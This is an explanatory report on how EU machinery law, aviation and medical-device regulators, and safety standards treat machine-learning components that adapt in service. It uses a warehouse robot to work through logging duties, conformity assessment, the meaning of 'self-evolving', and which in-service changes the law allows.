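The Machinery Regulation requires two logs. One covers interventions and every version of safety software uploaded after sale, and the maker must ensure it lasts five years from each upload. The other holds data on safety-related decisions in self-evolving machines for one year.

The one-year log can be small. If the warehouse robot's safety monitor records 100 bytes ten times a second, a year of continuous work takes about 32 GB, the same as about 19 minutes of uncompressed video from the camera described earlier. The log would show that the monitor registered no person in the aisle, but an engineer would also need the images to find out why.

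Both logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and the clause gives an injured worker no right to see them.

The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. It is unclear from the text whether a committed calibration offset counts as configuration. Recording the old value, the new value and the time would take almost no effort, and maintenance staff need to see how the offset changes over time anyway.

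### When an outside body must check the machine

Makers can assess many machines themselves, but for the categories in Part A of Annex I they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Part A includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the requirement then applies only to those systems.

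This wording is narrower than that of Annex III, which mentions neither machine learning nor safety functions. A residual adapter that only helps the arm lift boxes could therefore be self-evolving under Annex III without needing a notified body under Annex I. A neural network that detects people and stops the arm performs a safety function, so it could fall under both.

The rule for Part B of Annex I is less strict. Part B includes protective devices that detect people, such as a laser scanner sold as a safety component. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, makers can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, a notified body is compulsory here too. Harmonised standards are European standards that give makers a recognised way to meet the law.

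### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen network?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only machines that keep learning in service, or it could also cover a network that learned during development and was then frozen.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the wide reading because it sees the risk as coming from the unpredictability of learned behaviour, whenever the learning took place. Intertek would include networks trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. It sells AI assurance services and would gain work from this reading, but its argument has some support in the law. The criteria for putting a high-risk category in Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risk, and both can apply to a frozen network. Also, very few makers would sell a safety function that rewrites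 itself, so on the narrow reading the two Part A categories would cover hardly any products.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading. The phrase "intended evolution" refers to hazards that might arise during the machine's lifecycle, and a frozen network does not evolve by itself. It gives the same output for the same input throughout its service life, so the maker has no evolution to foresee.

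The narrow reading seems closer to the text of Annex III, while the wide one fits Annex I better. The choice between them could determine whether the packing-bench arm's makers may assess a frozen, built-in person detector themselves. Until the question is settled, they would be prudent to plan for assessment by a notified body.

Official guidance is late and incomplete. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, says the European Commission's guide was due in the last quarter of 2026 and that the available draft chapters may still change. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) include a sheet on the two self-evolving categories. Makers can ask their notified body how it applies that sheet, but only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

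### Why aviation approves frozen models

The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. For learned AI, developers do the safety work before release. They may record data in service and train an improved version, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. The time this assurance takes limits how often they can update.

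That approach fails for learning AI because nobody can qualify each version. A policy that updated its weights ten times a second would produce 36,000 versions an hour, while the test of 30,000 boxes described earlier takes a month per version. The FAA concludes that the safety case must cover the learning process. It treats this as a research topic and suggests that new rules might require active monitoring or recurrent certification.

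A tightly bounded adapter avoids part of this problem. If engineers can show that every correction the adapter could produce is safe, they do not have to approve each learned value. But the FAA roadmap does not provide for approval on that basis.

The draft industry standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is more restrictive. It covers only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Once deployed, a model is ordinary software that is either qualified or not. The August 2025 presentation of the draft lists preventing online learning as one way to limit risk.

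The draft also limits how critical a model's function may be. Aviation has five design assurance levels, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. The draft covers nothing more critical than level C, which is for functions whose failure is classed as "major". It leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue, even when all the training takes place offline, so a frozen walking policy like RMA's would be outside the first issue's scope. The first issue was planned for publication in June 2026, though the committee said the schedule could change.

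The concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, similarly covers offline learning with a model frozen at approval and excludes online learning. The paper is interim guidance, which EASA plans to expand as it moves towards formal rules. EASA followed it in November 2025 with a rulemaking proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for specific parts of aviation.

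Airliners carry hundreds of people and cannot stop when something goes wrong, so it would be a mistake to copy these limits directly to warehouse robots. The FAA proposes gaining experience with AI first on small drones and experimental aircraft, where society accepts more risk. The X-15 and the modified F-15 were also research aircraft, so their flights did not show that a passenger aircraft with adaptive control could pass certification.

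### Approving a change before it happens

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. A maker that stays within the plan does not need a new application for each change. The plan describes the planned changes and includes a protocol for developing and testing them and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Congress created this option in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

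The FDA does not regulate warehouse robots, but the maker of one could write a similar plan for a retrained policy that lifts film-wrapped boxes more slowly, at between 0.1 and 0.4 m/s. The protocol would require 30,000 lifts without a dangerous failure, followed by a staged release, and would set conditions for withdrawing the new version. The assessment would cover whether slower lifting leaves boxes above people's hands for longer. A retrained policy that passed these tests could go into service without another review, unless it also changed the robot's route through the aisles.

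Such a plan can include automatic changes, and changes that differ between devices, if the maker describes them. It might therefore serve as a template for regulating a bounded adapter. It would suit unrestricted weight updates poorly, because a regulator would have nothing specific to test if the maker promised only that the robot will "improve its gripping".

Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system may continue to learn without a new conformity assessment if its provider determined the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Act also requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The warehouse robot that learns to avoid a narrow aisle is a simple example of such a loop.

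### How the AI Act now relates to machinery

The AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The main dates are:

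| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect. According to the summary by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), these include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

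The rule on feedback loops is in one of the parts of the Act that the Omnibus lists, so it should carry over to machinery. The rule exempting predetermined changes is in a part that the Omnibus does not list. The Commission's new power covers only Annex III, so the Commission cannot use it to rewrite the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification.

That definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that affect the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. An adapter working within its documented limits should therefore not count as a substantial modification.

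But the definition seems to leave a gap. Suppose an outside company retrains the warehouse robot's policy and makes the robot more likely to drop boxes. If the remedy is to restore the old weights rather than add a guard, the change may not be "substantial", even though it made the robot more dangerous. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) records "slow progress" on guidance about this point after two meetings.

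Trade unions object to the delay in the new AI requirements. Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of AI Act duties such as those on data governance. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record that could explain the failure.

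EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, correctly notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full. These include the one-year log, but it is compulsory only for self-evolving machines. On the narrow reading, a forklift with a frozen detector would not need a log, and the unions' example would show a real gap in the law until the new requirements apply.

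For now, makers who follow AI Act standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding machinery requirements. This helps less than it could because most of those standards are still in development. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

### Safety standards and road vehicles

Engineers often argue against online learning by citing IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The 2010 edition marks both "dynamic reconfiguration" and the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation for or against them at SIL 1.

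These entries are weaker evidence than they first appear. "Dynamic reconfiguration" means moving software onto the remaining hardware after a fault, which is different from learning a new wheel radius. Developers can also use a "not recommended" technique if they justify it. The standard's rules for modifying safety software are a greater obstacle, because they require an authorised request and an analysis of how the change affects safety, followed by fresh verification. A safety monitor that changed its own program every minute could not follow that procedure.

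Road-vehicle law is also written for changes that the manufacturer issues. UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to run an audited system for managing software updates and to check whether an update affects an approved vehicle's compliance. It defines an update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version, including changes to configuration parameters. A value that the car learns in service fits this definition badly because it is not delivered as a package.

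Cars nevertheless adapt in service. Engine controllers have long corrected the fuel mixture from exhaust measurements, and they report a fault when the correction reaches its limit. The recommended treatment for a gyroscope offset is similar. This precedent gives little support for letting a self-driving car retrain its steering policy on the road, because engineers could not name a simple limit on what it might learn.

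### Three changes in the warehouse robot

The table applies the Machinery Regulation to the robot and to the arm at the packing bench. This is an interpretation of the text, not an official ruling.

| Change in service | Likely position | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope offset adapts within ±0.2° per second | Allowed | No safety function becomes unsafe if the heading is wrong |
| Residual adapter adds up to 0.05 radians per second | Allowed | The arm stays within its task and movement space, and people can correct it |
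| Protective distance falls from 1.42 to 1.14 metres | Barred | The robot may not loosen the limit itself |
| Protective distance rises from 1.42 to 1.63 metres | Usually allowed | The maker has assessed the effects of the stricter limit |

A gyroscope offset is the easiest of these to justify, but whether the law allows it to adapt depends on what uses the heading. If the learned offset is wrong by 0.2° per second and the robot drives for a minute at 1 m/s without help from the lidar, it ends up about 6 metres from its planned path. If a separate scanner still stops it for people, the result may be only a late delivery. But if the safety monitor uses the computed position to decide whether the robot is in a fenced aisle where it may go faster, the same error could permit the higher speed among people. The maker would then need another way to identify the aisle, such as a fixed marker that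 the monitor reads directly.

The residual adapter learns in service, so it is probably self-evolving on either reading. If a separate monitor performs all the safety functions, the adapter should not need a notified body under Part A. Its authority limit alone does not keep the arm within its movement space, so it also needs the check on accumulated movement. The space the makers assess would have to include the 2 cm that this check allows, plus any movement while the arm stops. An off switch and a reset would let staff correct the arm, provided the arm can switch to the base policy or stop safely at any moment.

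The AI Act's definition of a safety component gives makers another reason to limit what the adapter can do. The European Union has excluded from it AI that only optimises performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An adapter that could push the arm into a person would therefore be a safety component, even if its purpose was to lift boxes faster. It could fall under the 2028 requirements if the law also required an outside assessment. If fixed limits prevent a faulty adapter from hurting anyone, its makers have a good argument that it is not a safety component.

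The clause on uncontrolled parameter changes applies whether the robot changes the protective distance threshold itself or a number used to calculate it, such as the stopping time. If a machine-learning model supplied the stopping time, that model would also become part of a safety function, and the manufacturer would probably need a notified body to assess it.

A site can still get a shorter distance lawfully. If the makers fit better brakes, they can measure the new stopping time with a full load and hot brakes, revise the risk assessment, and release new safety settings. The robot then records the new version in its five-year log.
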